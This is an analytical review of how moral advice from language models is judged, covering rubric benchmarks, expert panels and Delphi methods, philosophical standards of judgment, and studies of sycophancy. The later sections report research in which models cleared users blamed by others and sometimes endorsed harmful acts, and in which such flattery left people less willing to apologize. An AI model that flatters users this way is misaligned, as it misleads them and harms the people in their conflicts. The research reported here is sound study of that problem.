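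The 44 per cent figure depends heavily on which model is the judge. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 failed 48 per cent of the criteria written by humans, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 43 per cent and Kimi K2.5 failed 30 per cent. All three agreed on a failure for only 24 per cent of these criteria. Still, each judge failed criteria written by humans more often than those written by models, so the experts probably did break the rule fairly often.

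Some of the changes look fair. In a dilemma about whether to take medication, one criterion required the answer to mention the bad precedent of making a habit of ignoring a therapist's advice, which a good answer could easily leave out. The replacement requires the answer to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the person's reasons for hesitating, but it is hard to imagine an answer that would fail this. On the criteria that changed, average scores rose from 58.5 to 96.3 per cent for three leading models and from 54.1 to 94.4 per cent for two small ones, which is too high to show which models reason well.

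The experts also had to make each criterion "highly specific to the moral case", but GPT-5.4 didn't see this instruction when it checked their work. The two instructions can conflict. In the brother's case, an expert might require the answer to ask whether his sister has ever said what she would want to know. Most answers that strangers like would probably leave this out, so a judge might reject the criterion and replace it with "considers the sister's interests". Every answer would then pass, including one that told him to do what she had asked him not to do.

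Models did nearly all the work at this stage. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged, rewrote and reviewed the criteria, and their own scores went up. The concern is that models may share an idea of what a good answer contains, and criteria that fit this idea will be easy for all of them to meet. Deliberate favouritism is not the concern, since the scores of all 13 models rose by similar amounts.

Zhu and Lazar add that nobody can say whether a score of 60 per cent is good or bad without human answers to compare it with. The experts' arguments for opposite verdicts almost provide such a comparison, but the scale is unclear. Chiu and colleagues describe scores from 0 to 100, which would put the experts at about 54 and the leading models ahead at about 70. But their printed formula gives scores from −1 to 1. On that scale, the experts' scores of 0.53 and 0.55 would mean that they earned about 77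 per cent of the weight, which would put them ahead of the models. The dilemmas also differed, so even a clear scale would allow only a rough comparison.

Zhu and Lazar have shown that the original scores were weak evidence of poor moral reasoning, because they depend so much on how the criteria are worded. They have not shown that models reason as well as experts, and they acknowledge that rubrics of this kind don't test whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it. The brother will also get only the model's answer, not what it could list if asked for a rubric.

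### Dilemmas without signposts

MoReBench's dilemmas do some of the work for the model. The Himalayan case names the symptoms, the missing information and the two options, and ends with a direct question. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that spotting what matters in a messy situation is itself a large part of moral skill. (Lazar was one of the researchers, so he has contributed to both a sceptical and an optimistic paper on the subject.)

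The researchers ran two experiments with six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and some lay people had to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, say how important each was and why, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. The first experiment used 12 dilemmas from published research. For the second, the researchers chose 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. They also collected answers from professional philosophers.

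Both experiments used lay raters from Prolific, 590 in the first and 586 in the second, who compared two answers at a time. The percentages below, derived from the published estimates, give each model's chance of beating the lay answer on identifying what mattered.

| Model | Published dilemmas | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
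| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard dilemmas make models look more competent than they are. The results support this, but the experiments differed in more than their stories. The second had new lay writers and mostly British raters, whereas most raters in the first were North American. Models may also have seen the published dilemmas in training. A cleaner test would have used the same stories with and without the distracting details. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at finding the relevant facts.

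The philosophers did no better than the lay writers on any of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues take this to mean that lay people reasoned about as well as professionals on these stories. But the raters were also lay people, and they may have missed whatever the philosophers did better, or found it fussy. The researchers also picked the best of three philosophers' answers to each story and the best of about five lay answers, which slightly favored the lay writers. The result therefore shows that the philosophers' answers did not win more approval from lay raters, but testing whether they contained better reasoning would require expert raters or a rubric.

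### What a rubric adds to a rating

A rubric shows why an answer lost points, which a panel's overall score of 5 out of 7 does not. If the answer to the brother doesn't address how good his evidence is, a reader can see that it lost marks for this and dispute the criterion or its weight. Warmth and polish influence raters less when they answer a list of yes-or-no questions than when they give a single overall impression, although they may still give a confident answer the benefit of the doubt. Philosophers who disagree about whether the brother should tell his sister might agree on most of what he should consider first.

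Adding up points can also misjudge an answer when one consideration outweighs all the others. Suppose the sister's wish not to hear such news from family would settle the matter for her brother. No criterion can have a weight above 3, so in a rubric as long as the Himalayan one, an answer that ignored her wish but covered everything else could score 94 per cent. Experts could make some criteria compulsory, but they would have to know which consideration was decisive for this particular man.

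The weights also come from the expert, not the advice-seeker. A rubric measures whether an answer covers what an expert thinks is relevant and reasons about it clearly. The brother could read an answer that scores 94, follow every step of its reasoning and still be unable to accept it, and the score would not reflect this.

A rubric could still help show what he would accept. Reflective endorsement requires him to hear the objections to the advice he received, and the criteria that the answer failed to meet can serve as those objections. A researcher could show him these criteria and ask whether he still wants to follow the advice.

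## Delphi surveys and consensus panels in bioethics

Neither averaging philosophers' scores nor following a single philosopher shows how much philosophers disagree. Medical researchers face a similar problem when doctors have to choose treatments without good evidence, so they have developed formal methods for questioning a panel of experts and reporting how far its members agree. Bioethicists can use the same methods. Some research teams have asked panels of ethicists or doctors to judge language models' answers, though mostly in simpler ways.

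### How a Delphi survey runs

In a *Delphi survey*, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s, according to RAND's user manual, and first used it for forecasting. The first journal article about it was *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, by Dalkey and Helmer (1963), who wanted the "most reliable opinion consensus" from a group of experts.

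*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), by the same Helmer, describes a version with four questionnaires. After each round, the researchers find the range that contains the middle half of the answers and invite anyone outside it to defend their answer or reconsider. Suppose a panel estimates the chance that a woman in the sister's position would later be glad her brother had told her, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 50 to 70 per cent. The researchers would invite a panellist who said 20 per cent to defend that estimate or reconsider it.

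Many medical Delphi surveys now ask people whether they agree with a list of proposed statements. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) give an unusually full account of one in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a guideline on what researchers should report when they use consensus methods. The survey was not about an ethical question, but anyone running a Delphi in bioethics has to make the same choices:

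1. A steering committee drew up 56 possible items for a checklist, mostly from a review of earlier research, and voted on which ones to put to the panel.
2. The committee invited 133 people, and 72 agreed to take part. They came from six continents and had clinical, research, policy or patient experience. No committee member sat on the panel.
3. The committee fixed the threshold before the first vote. An item passed if at least 80 per cent of respondents chose "agree" or "strongly agree", so neutral votes counted against it.
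4. Panellists voted and commented anonymously. Between rounds they saw what percentage had chosen each option, along with the relevant comments.
5. An item had to pass in two rounds. The committee revised or dropped items that fell short. If an item passed in the first round and failed in the second, the committee called it "unstable", revised it and put it to a third vote.
6. The committee had planned three rounds, with the option of more, and stopped after three. It then settled the final list of 35 items in three online meetings.

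Making an item pass twice is a limited test of whether people still accept it after reading what others think. None of the Ethicist studies asked raters to look at an answer again. The drop from 56 items to 35 doesn't show how many items the panel rejected, because the committee also combined, split and reworded items and made the final decision on all of them. Readers of any Delphi study therefore need to know what happened after the final vote.

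Gattrell and colleagues complain that published consensus studies often leave out how the organizers chose the panel, how many people answered each round and what counted as consensus. The last omission is probably the worst, because an organizer who sees that 74 per cent of the panel agrees can then set the threshold at 70 and announce a consensus.

### Conferences and hospital committees

In other methods, people meet in person. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health. Doctors, researchers and members of the public listened to experts and advocates, often for two days or more, and continued until they agreed on a written statement.

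Panellists who meet in person can question each other and clear up misunderstandings quickly. But everyone can also see who is delaying agreement, and the easiest way to finish is to make the wording vaguer. A conference on the brother's problem might agree that he should "give due weight to his sister's wishes", which people on both sides could sign. An anonymous Delphi panellist can disagree without being identified, although she can't ask the others what they meant.

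Hospital ethics committees also meet face to face, but they usually advise on a real case, such as whether to keep treating an unconscious patient whose children disagree. A committee can talk to the children and learn what the patient used to say about life support. For someone like the brother, this would probably help more than a larger panel, since his sister's wishes could change the answer. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, Craig Klugman, a bioethics professor who sits on a hospital ethics committee, worries that clinicians will bypass these committees. He says doctors often dislike an ethicist's answer, and that an AI is "less likely to offer a challenge".

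### The RAND/UCLA rule for disagreement

In the 1980s, RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method that combines private ratings with a meeting. They wanted to know how often doctors performed unnecessary operations or failed to perform necessary ones.

As Fitch and colleagues explain, the panellists first receive a review of the evidence and a list of specific types of patient, sometimes thousands of them. Working alone at home, they rate the operation for each type from 1 (expected harms greatly outweigh expected benefits) to 9 (expected benefits greatly outweigh expected harms). They then meet for a day or two, see how the ratings were spread, discuss the differences and individually rate the operation again for each type. The moderator doesn't push them to agree. The meeting is meant to show which disagreements are real and which came from tiredness or misreading.

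A median rating of 7 to 9 makes an operation "appropriate" for that type of patient, 4 to 6 makes it "uncertain" and 1 to 3 makes it "inappropriate". If the panel disagrees, however, the operation counts as uncertain whatever the median. Under the usual rule, a nine-member panel disagrees when at least three members give ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three give 7 to 9.

Suppose nine panellists rate, on the same scale, whether following a model's advice to the brother would do more harm or good, and their ratings are 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8.

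| Way of summarizing the ratings | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 52 ÷ 9 | 5.8 |
| Median alone | The fifth of the nine ratings is 7 | Appropriate |
| Usual RAND/UCLA rule | Three low ratings and six high ones | Uncertain |
| Newer RAND/UCLA rule | Spread of 3.0, with 4.0 allowed | Appropriate |
| 80 per cent threshold, with 7 to 9 as agreement | 67 per cent agree | No consensus |

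The average is the least informative of these. Six panelists like the advice, three think it would do serious harm, and nobody gave a 5 or a 6. A panel that was mildly unsure about the advice, with two 5s and seven 6s, would have the same average.

The newer rule, from the same manual, uses the ratings between the 30th and 70th percentiles, which here run from 4.6 to 7.6, a spread of 3.0. Under this rule, the panel disagrees only if the spread is more than 2.35 plus 1.5 times the distance between the middle of that range and 5, the middle of the scale. The middle of the range is 6.1, so the limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.1, or 4.0, and the panel does not disagree. The rule allows a lopsided panel a wider spread than an evenly divided one. Fitch and colleagues think the newer rule makes more sense, and they doubt that a panel split eight to four, which is also a two-to-one split, really disagrees.

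That may be reasonable for a heart operation, where somebody has to draw up a policy. For moral advice the usual rule seems better, because the brother would want to know that a third of the panel expected the advice to do far more harm than good. But under the usual rule, one rating can change the result. If the panellist who gave a 3 had given a 4, only two low ratings would remain and the advice would become "appropriate". It is safer to publish all nine ratings.

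An "uncertain" result can also mean that most panelists gave a 5, either because the harms and benefits seemed equal or because they couldn't tell. *Appropriateness rating*, a guide to a medical imaging committee's ratings, separates this case from disagreement by listing "May Be Appropriate (with Disagreement)" as its own category.

The method also has a stricter label than "appropriate", which is "necessary", for operations that it would be wrong not to offer. A panel could likewise agree that telling the sister is reasonable without agreeing that keeping quiet would be wrong. A study that collects only ratings of whether the advice is good can't distinguish these two judgments.

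When panellists start talking about their own hospitals, the moderator reminds them to think of an average patient and an average doctor. This transfers badly to moral advice. In medicine, the long list of patient types partly makes up for the averaging, but nobody is likely to write a similar list for families.

### Panels that judged models' answers

The panels that have judged language models rarely used several rounds. In *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024) asked six ethicists to rate GPT-4's responses to eight ethical problems from medicine. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5. GPT-4 scored highest on technical clarity (4.7) and non-technical clarity (4.4), and lowest on depth and acceptability (both 3.8).

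Two of the six measures in that average were of clarity, and without them it falls to about 3.9. More importantly, the ethicists often disagreed. Their reliability score was 0.54, which means, very roughly, that half of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the responses and the rest from the raters. With so few ethicists and problems, the true score could plausibly be between 0.30 and 0.71.

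The ethicists' comments are more useful than their scores. They thought GPT-4 could identify the main issues but misapplied some principles. For example, *From bytes to bedside* (Balas, 2023) reports that GPT-4 sometimes treated a patient's emotional state as if it settled whether the patient could make decisions. This is a mistake because a frightened patient may still fully understand what she is refusing.

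*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) treated a panel's majority as the right answer. Five physicians gave yes-or-no answers to 44 cases about patients' autonomy. GPT-4o at first matched the majority on 27 cases, Llama 3.1 on 26 and Gemini 1.5 on 22. The researchers then adjusted the prompts until agreement stopped improving, and the scores rose to 39, 40 and 38.

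In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could proceed. When the researchers asked instead whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", it answered no. The second answer is better, but the new wording strongly hints at it. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same 44 cases they had used to adjust the prompts, so the higher scores don't show that the models would do better on new cases.

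HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, uses far more doctors. They wrote criteria for good answers, and some also judged whether particular answers met them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Typically two doctors had applied the same criterion to the same answer, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. The doctors passed 77 per cent of answers overall. If they had passed that share at random, two doctors would have disagreed about 35 per cent of the time, so the real doctors disagreed less often than chance would predict, though not enormously so.

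Differences between individual doctors, including how strictly they graded, explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders barely changed the rate of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but that genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A panel judging advice to the brother might split for the same reason, with some members assuming that his sister would want to know and others that she wouldn't. But missing context explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would not prevent most splits.

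Two studies point to other weaknesses in such criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians who applied the same criteria to Chinese models' medical answers. The groups mostly agreed but had trouble with plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compares the scores of medical answers before and after errors are inserted. The score may not change if no criterion covers the error. The results also varied with which of three models did the grading.

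Doctors disagreed most when they decided cases themselves instead of grading answers. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 among the physicians in the study by Mugu and colleagues. The cases probably explain much of the difference. Chandak and colleagues looked for dilemmas with real conflicts of values, while rules about parental consent settle a case like the broken elbow.

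Chandak and colleagues also put each dilemma to 12 models ten times. Eleven of them gave the same answer every time on at least half of the dilemmas, and the models were no less consistent where the physicians were divided. The wording stayed the same, so this doesn't conflict with evidence that rewording a question can change a model's verdict. The models often acknowledged values on both sides, but a patient who read a model's firm recommendation might never learn that the physicians had split 13 to 12.

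### Conformity, selection and error

Even a carefully run panel can agree for bad reasons. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that opinions in a Delphi survey usually move closer together from round to round. Panellists may be learning from each other, or they may be getting tired of defending unusual answers. Helmer's procedure asks only people outside the middle range to justify their answers, which makes it easier for them to move towards the middle than to keep their original view.

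Defenders of Delphi surveys can reply that anonymity protects junior panellists from senior ones, and that nobody has to change their vote. That removes pressure from individual colleagues, but learning that 85 per cent of them disagree is a kind of pressure too. Researchers could measure its effect by showing half of the panel only the percentages and the other half only the comments. If the group that saw only percentages converged just as much, the reasons given in the comments would not be needed to explain the convergence.

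Agreement can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if panellists who don't support an item drop out. The ACCORD rounds had 58, 54 and 51 respondents. Suppose 45 of 58 panellists support an item, which is 78 per cent and not enough to pass. If seven of the other 13 leave, support rises to 45 of 51, or 88 per cent. Nothing suggests this happened in ACCORD, but organizers should check how those who left had voted.

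The choice of panellists can determine a panel's verdict. In an example from Fitch and colleagues, heart specialists might favour opening an artery with a balloon while surgeons on the same panel think it highly inappropriate, so the verdict would depend on how many of each the organizers invited. They also cite a study that ran three randomly selected panels on each of two treatments. The panels agreed with each other less about hysterectomy than about heart procedures, for which there was better evidence. Moral questions often have no trial evidence, so the choice of panellists may matter even more. A mixed panel helps, but the only direct check is to recruit a second panel the same way and compare the results.

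Two panels can agree with each other and both be wrong. Gattrell and colleagues describe formal expert consensus as more reliable than individual opinion, but as with lay raters, that depends on how independent the experts' judgments are. There is some outside evidence for medical panels, since Fitch and colleagues report that appropriateness ratings agree rather well with models of cost-effectiveness. Nobody has an equivalent check for a panel judging whether to tell a sister about an affair.

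The philosopher Jonathan Moreno's *Deciding Together* (1995) is a standard discussion of what moral authority a consensus in bioethics can have. One defence of that authority is that a hospital needs a single policy, and its staff may have good reason to accept one that came from a fair process even if they would have chosen differently. This is a fairly strong argument for hospital committees, but it doesn't help a panel that judges advice to the brother, because he isn't making policy and doesn't need an answer that strangers can all accept.

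### A panel for moral advice

A panel could still find faults in a model's answers that lay raters miss. A reasonable protocol would borrow the Delphi's anonymity and the RAND/UCLA treatment of disagreement:

1. Recruit 15 people: five with training in ethics, five who work with families, such as counsellors and clergy, and five who have faced the problem themselves. For the brother's letter, the last group should include people who learned of an affair from a relative as well as people who had to decide whether to tell. Report how many people declined.
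2. Publish the questions, the number of rounds and the rule for disagreement in advance.
3. Before showing any advice, ask each panellist for their own verdict and for the facts they would most want to know. Where the advice-seeker can supply those facts, pass them on to everyone.
4. Show several answers to each letter, some by people and some by models, rewritten in a common style and in a different order for each panellist, since order affects even ethicists.
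5. Have panellists rate each answer alone, from 1 to 9, once for whether following it would do more good than harm and once for the quality of its reasons. Ask for a written explanation of both ratings.
6. Circulate the explanations without names or percentages, and have everyone rate the answers again. Stop after this second round whether or not the panel agrees.
7. Publish every rating from both rounds, the number of people who dropped out and the minority's explanations at full length.

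Under the RAND/UCLA rule, a panel of 14 to 16 is in disagreement when at least five people rate at each end of the scale. If all five people with experience of the problem thought an answer harmful and the other ten liked it, the result would be "uncertain". With only two such people, the others could outvote them and the answer would pass. People with experience can be wrong about someone else's family. For example, a woman whose marriage survived the news may underestimate the risk. That is another reason to have five such people and to publish what they write.

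Removing the author's name won't be enough to hide the source. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared doctors' and ChatGPT's advice about medicines, all three evaluators could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT. Rewriting the answers should make the source harder to identify, but the organizers should still ask panellists at the end to guess who wrote each answer, and check whether their guesses correlate with their ratings.

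The exercise would take weeks, so it suits a developer testing a model on a few dozen letters better than a man who will see his sister on Sunday. He might still find the published dissent on a similar letter useful. If the panellists who rated the advice 2 or 3 all wrote that some people would rather not hear such news from family, he would know to find out whether his sister feels that way before he speaks.

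## Observers and advice-seekers judging the same case

These panels, from crowdworkers to ethicists, all judge other people's problems. Whether that is a weakness depends partly on what a good judgment should match. Philosophers have developed two standards: how an ideal outsider would react, and what the person with the problem would want for themselves if they knew more.

### Two idealized judges

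The best-known account of the outsider is Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018) summarizes Firth's observer as someone who knows everything, can picture all of it vividly, has no stake in the matter or passions about it, is consistent, and is otherwise human. Firth considered adding love and compassion, but decided that they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Campbell disagrees and makes benevolence essential. The idea is older than Firth. The philosopher Jason Kawall notes that some readers have taken David Hume and Adam Smith for ideal-observer theorists.

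Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his situation, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. This idealized version, A+, then says what he would want A to seek if he were in A's place. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids. A+ doesn't say what he wants for himself because his needs differ from A's. For instance, A might need more information, which A+ has no use for.

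Michael Smith applied a similar test to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a person has reason to do what his fully rational self would want him to do in his actual circumstances. In an example Smith used later, a man has just lost a squash match and is furious. His fully rational self would walk over and shake hands, but would want the actual man to leave, because the actual man would probably hit his opponent if he got close enough. The brother's better self might likewise tell the sister calmly over dinner, but want the real brother to write her a letter.

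*Reflective endorsement* is a more modest version of this second standard, but learning even a single fact can change what a person wants. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on theories of this kind, gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot without consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way.

### The sister's claim

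Suppose an ideal observer and a better-informed version of the brother both know how his choice would turn out. If he tells his sister about the affair, she will leave her husband and be happier within two years, but she will never again feel as close to her brother. If he keeps quiet, the affair will end, she will never find out, and the siblings will stay close. The observer has no tie to either of them and might well approve of telling her, since she gains more than her brother loses. But if closeness to his sister matters more to the brother than almost anything else, his better-informed self might want him to keep quiet.

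Both judges have the facts right. Even a panel that agreed perfectly with the ideal observer would be wrong about what this brother would endorse.

It is also far from obvious that the brother's endorsement should settle the matter, since his sister has more at stake. Railton uses A+ to determine only what is good *for* a person. For moral rightness, he asks what it would be rational to approve if the interests of everyone affected counted equally, again with full and vivid information. He accepts that someone can fully understand what justice requires and not care.

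The problem is clearer if the husband is the one seeking advice. He asks a model whether to confess, and its advice is to say nothing. He could learn all the facts, hear every objection, think for a year and still accept this advice. The advice would then have his reflective endorsement, but his wife would still have a serious complaint. Strangers who disapproved would be poor predictors of what he would endorse, but they might be right about what he owes her.

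Smith hoped to close this gap by arguing that fully rational people would converge on what to want in any given circumstances, so the husband's better self would agree with everyone else's. Railton doesn't assume this convergence, and there is no obvious way to test for it. Without that assumption, researchers have to say whether they are trying to predict the advice-seeker's considered view or to judge the advice morally, because the same rating can be accurate for one purpose and wrong for the other.

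### Predicting what someone else would choose

Most of the evidence on how well people predict what others would choose comes from medicine. When a patient can't communicate, doctors usually ask a relative to make the decision the patient would have made, a rule called substituted judgment. Researchers test relatives by comparing their predictions with the answers of patients who can still speak for themselves. In *Substituted judgment*, for example, researchers asked elderly people with chronic illnesses whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia, then compared their answers with the predictions of close relatives and doctors.

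Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. According to Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), a summary on a medical blog, the figure ranged from about 58 to 70 per cent across several kinds of scenario. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than the relatives the law would have appointed by default.

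Whether 68 per cent accuracy is good depends on how many patients want the treatment. If 70 per cent do, someone who knows nothing about the patient and always answers "treat" will be right 70 per cent of the time. If surrogates also say "treat" in 70 per cent of cases, they will agree with patients 58 per cent of the time by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. An accuracy of 68 per cent would then be only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfection.

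Strangers might therefore do nearly as well as family on average by saying what most people want. They would do badly on people with unusual wishes, such as a sister who would rather her brother didn't tell her about an affair. Raters also have only two paragraphs to go on, much less than relatives who have known the patient for decades.

These studies compare one stated choice with another, usually about an imaginary illness, and don't measure whether the patient would endorse the choice on reflection. A daughter may predict that her father would refuse resuscitation once he understood what it involved. If he says he wants it before he understands it, her prediction counts as wrong. Relatives could therefore be better or worse at predicting a patient's considered view than the 68 per cent figure suggests.

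Railton's theory predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than third parties do, although he says he cannot vouch for this. On his account, people learn what suits them largely from experience, as when a student who planned to be a mathematician takes some courses and finds that philosophy fits him better. The brother's advantage over the strangers comes from knowing his sister. He has probably never discovered an affair in the family before, so he has had no practice at this kind of decision.

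### Advising and choosing

People also seem to use different standards when they advise others than when they choose for themselves. Kray and Gonzalez (1999), in *Differential weighting in choice versus advice*, found that advisers gave more weight to whichever feature of the options seemed most important. In *Idealistic advice and pragmatic choice* (2012), Danziger, Montal and Barkan found that people favoured idealistic considerations more when advising than when choosing. This might happen with moral advice because a stranger who recommends candour doesn't have to face the person it upsets.

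Doctors show a similar gap. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, described two operations for colon cancer, one with more deaths but fewer unpleasant complications. Of the doctors who imagined having the cancer, 37.8 per cent chose the deadlier operation, while 24.5 per cent of those advising a patient recommended it.

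These are again stated choices, and the gap doesn't show which answer is better. The doctors may have understood the complications more vividly when they imagined suffering them, or they may have thought more clearly about survival without imagining that. For the Ethicist panels, the gap means that "What should he do?" and "What would you do?" are different questions. The researchers told the Wharton raters to imagine that the letter was their own, so the raters presumably answered a question somewhere in between.

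### Users who hear that they were right

So far the advice-seeker looks like the better judge of advice, at least of which advice he would accept, although people who ask whether they behaved badly usually hope to hear that they didn't.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to this hope. They took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users say who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case. The researchers asked 11 models to give only a verdict on each post, and on average the models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases. A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, with the same title, lists the models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight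 models. The researchers ran them between March and August 2025.

The human figure for these posts is zero only because Cheng and colleagues selected posts on that basis. They took the top comment as the forum's verdict, so some of the cases may have been less clear-cut. They report that the result held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead.

The article's headline figure is that models affirm users' actions 49 per cent more often than people do, but this seems to be an average of three gaps in percentage points: 48 on general requests for advice, 51 on the Reddit posts and 47 on statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The last figure covers only responses that explicitly took a side, typically about 1,400 out of 6,560 per model. Models therefore explicitly endorsed harmful acts in roughly a tenth of all responses to these statements, which is still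 bad but far below half.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. Forum users had blamed the poster in each case, while GPT-4o had cleared them. Participants then read a reply in GPT-4o's style that sided with either the poster or the forum users. In the third experiment, participants chatted live with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own past. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the participant's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

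Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right, how good the responses were, and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, doing something to improve matters or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how people who heard agreement differed from those who heard criticism. The first two measures are in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair | Rated quality |
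|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 | 9% higher |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 | 15% higher |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 | 9% higher |

People who heard agreement also trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had heard criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had heard agreement. The model's agreeable responses were less likely to mention the other person.

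Labelling the reply as human raised its ratings but did not change its effect on people's judgments. This fits the finding from the laptop experiments that how much people approve of advice does not always match how much it influences them.

### What the experiments with GPT-4o can support

Everyone heard either approval or condemnation, with no neutral group for comparison, so the agreeable model may have made people less willing to apologize, or the critical one may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. That is a real difficulty, but a group that discussed the conflict with nobody would have helped separate the two explanations.

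The live chat also lacks an outside verdict on who was in the wrong. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and the researchers assigned GPT-4o's stance without regard to what had happened. A person who was in the right and felt less need to apologize after a chat may have been better off for it. The imagined conflicts have less of this problem because the forum had judged the original posters to be in the wrong.

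The preference for agreement is also fairly small. A rise of 9 per cent in the live chat, or about half a point, implies that people whom the model criticized still gave it about 5 out of 7. Having a stake in the answer shifted their marks without deciding them. (All of these answers came straight after the reading or the chat, though other research has followed users of agreeable models for three weeks.)

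The comparison between imagined and real conflicts matters most for the Ethicist panels. People who imagined being the author preferred agreement at least as much as people discussing their own lives, and agreement changed their judgments more. The experiments also differed in other ways: one used a single reply and the other a conversation, and people remember their own conflicts in far more detail. Still, asking raters to imagine being the letter writer may make them want to be told they are right, even though they have none of his knowledge of the situation.

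### The same conflict from both sides

A Reddit forum's verdicts can be wrong, so a better test of sycophancy would not rely on them. One option is to describe the same conflict from each side and see whether a model sides with both people. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls siding with both the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent judgments.

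*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports such a test on 1,591 pairs of descriptions, using a chatbot with four personas. The chatbot cleared both sides in 24.6 per cent of pairs with the baseline persona, 40.7 per cent with a mildly sycophantic one and 62.7 per cent with a strongly sycophantic one.

An "objective" persona still cleared both sides in 19.4 per cent of pairs. Some of these verdicts may be correct, since two people can fall out without either being at fault. If so, the baseline persona's 24.6 per cent overstates its flattery, perhaps by a lot. Different measures of sycophancy can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test that mostly measures agreement about facts, but the least sycophantic on a test from *ELEPHANT* (2025) that measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. *ELEPHANT* also found that the human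 preference datasets used in training reward this protection.

A model might tell a man that his sister deserves the truth about her husband, and tell the husband that his meddling brother-in-law should respect his privacy. Each man might rate the advice he got a 6. Neither rating would show that the two pieces of advice conflict, but a stranger who read both conversations would see it immediately.

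### When to trust which judge

Observers have the advantage when the question is whether the advice-seeker behaved badly and his own account includes the main facts. Most people describe a quarrel in their own favour. If observers read only his version and still blame him, the missing facts would probably make things worse for him, so their verdict deserves some weight. It deserves much less if they take his side, because they haven't heard from anyone else. Observers' judgments should also count for more when the advice would harm someone outside the conversation.

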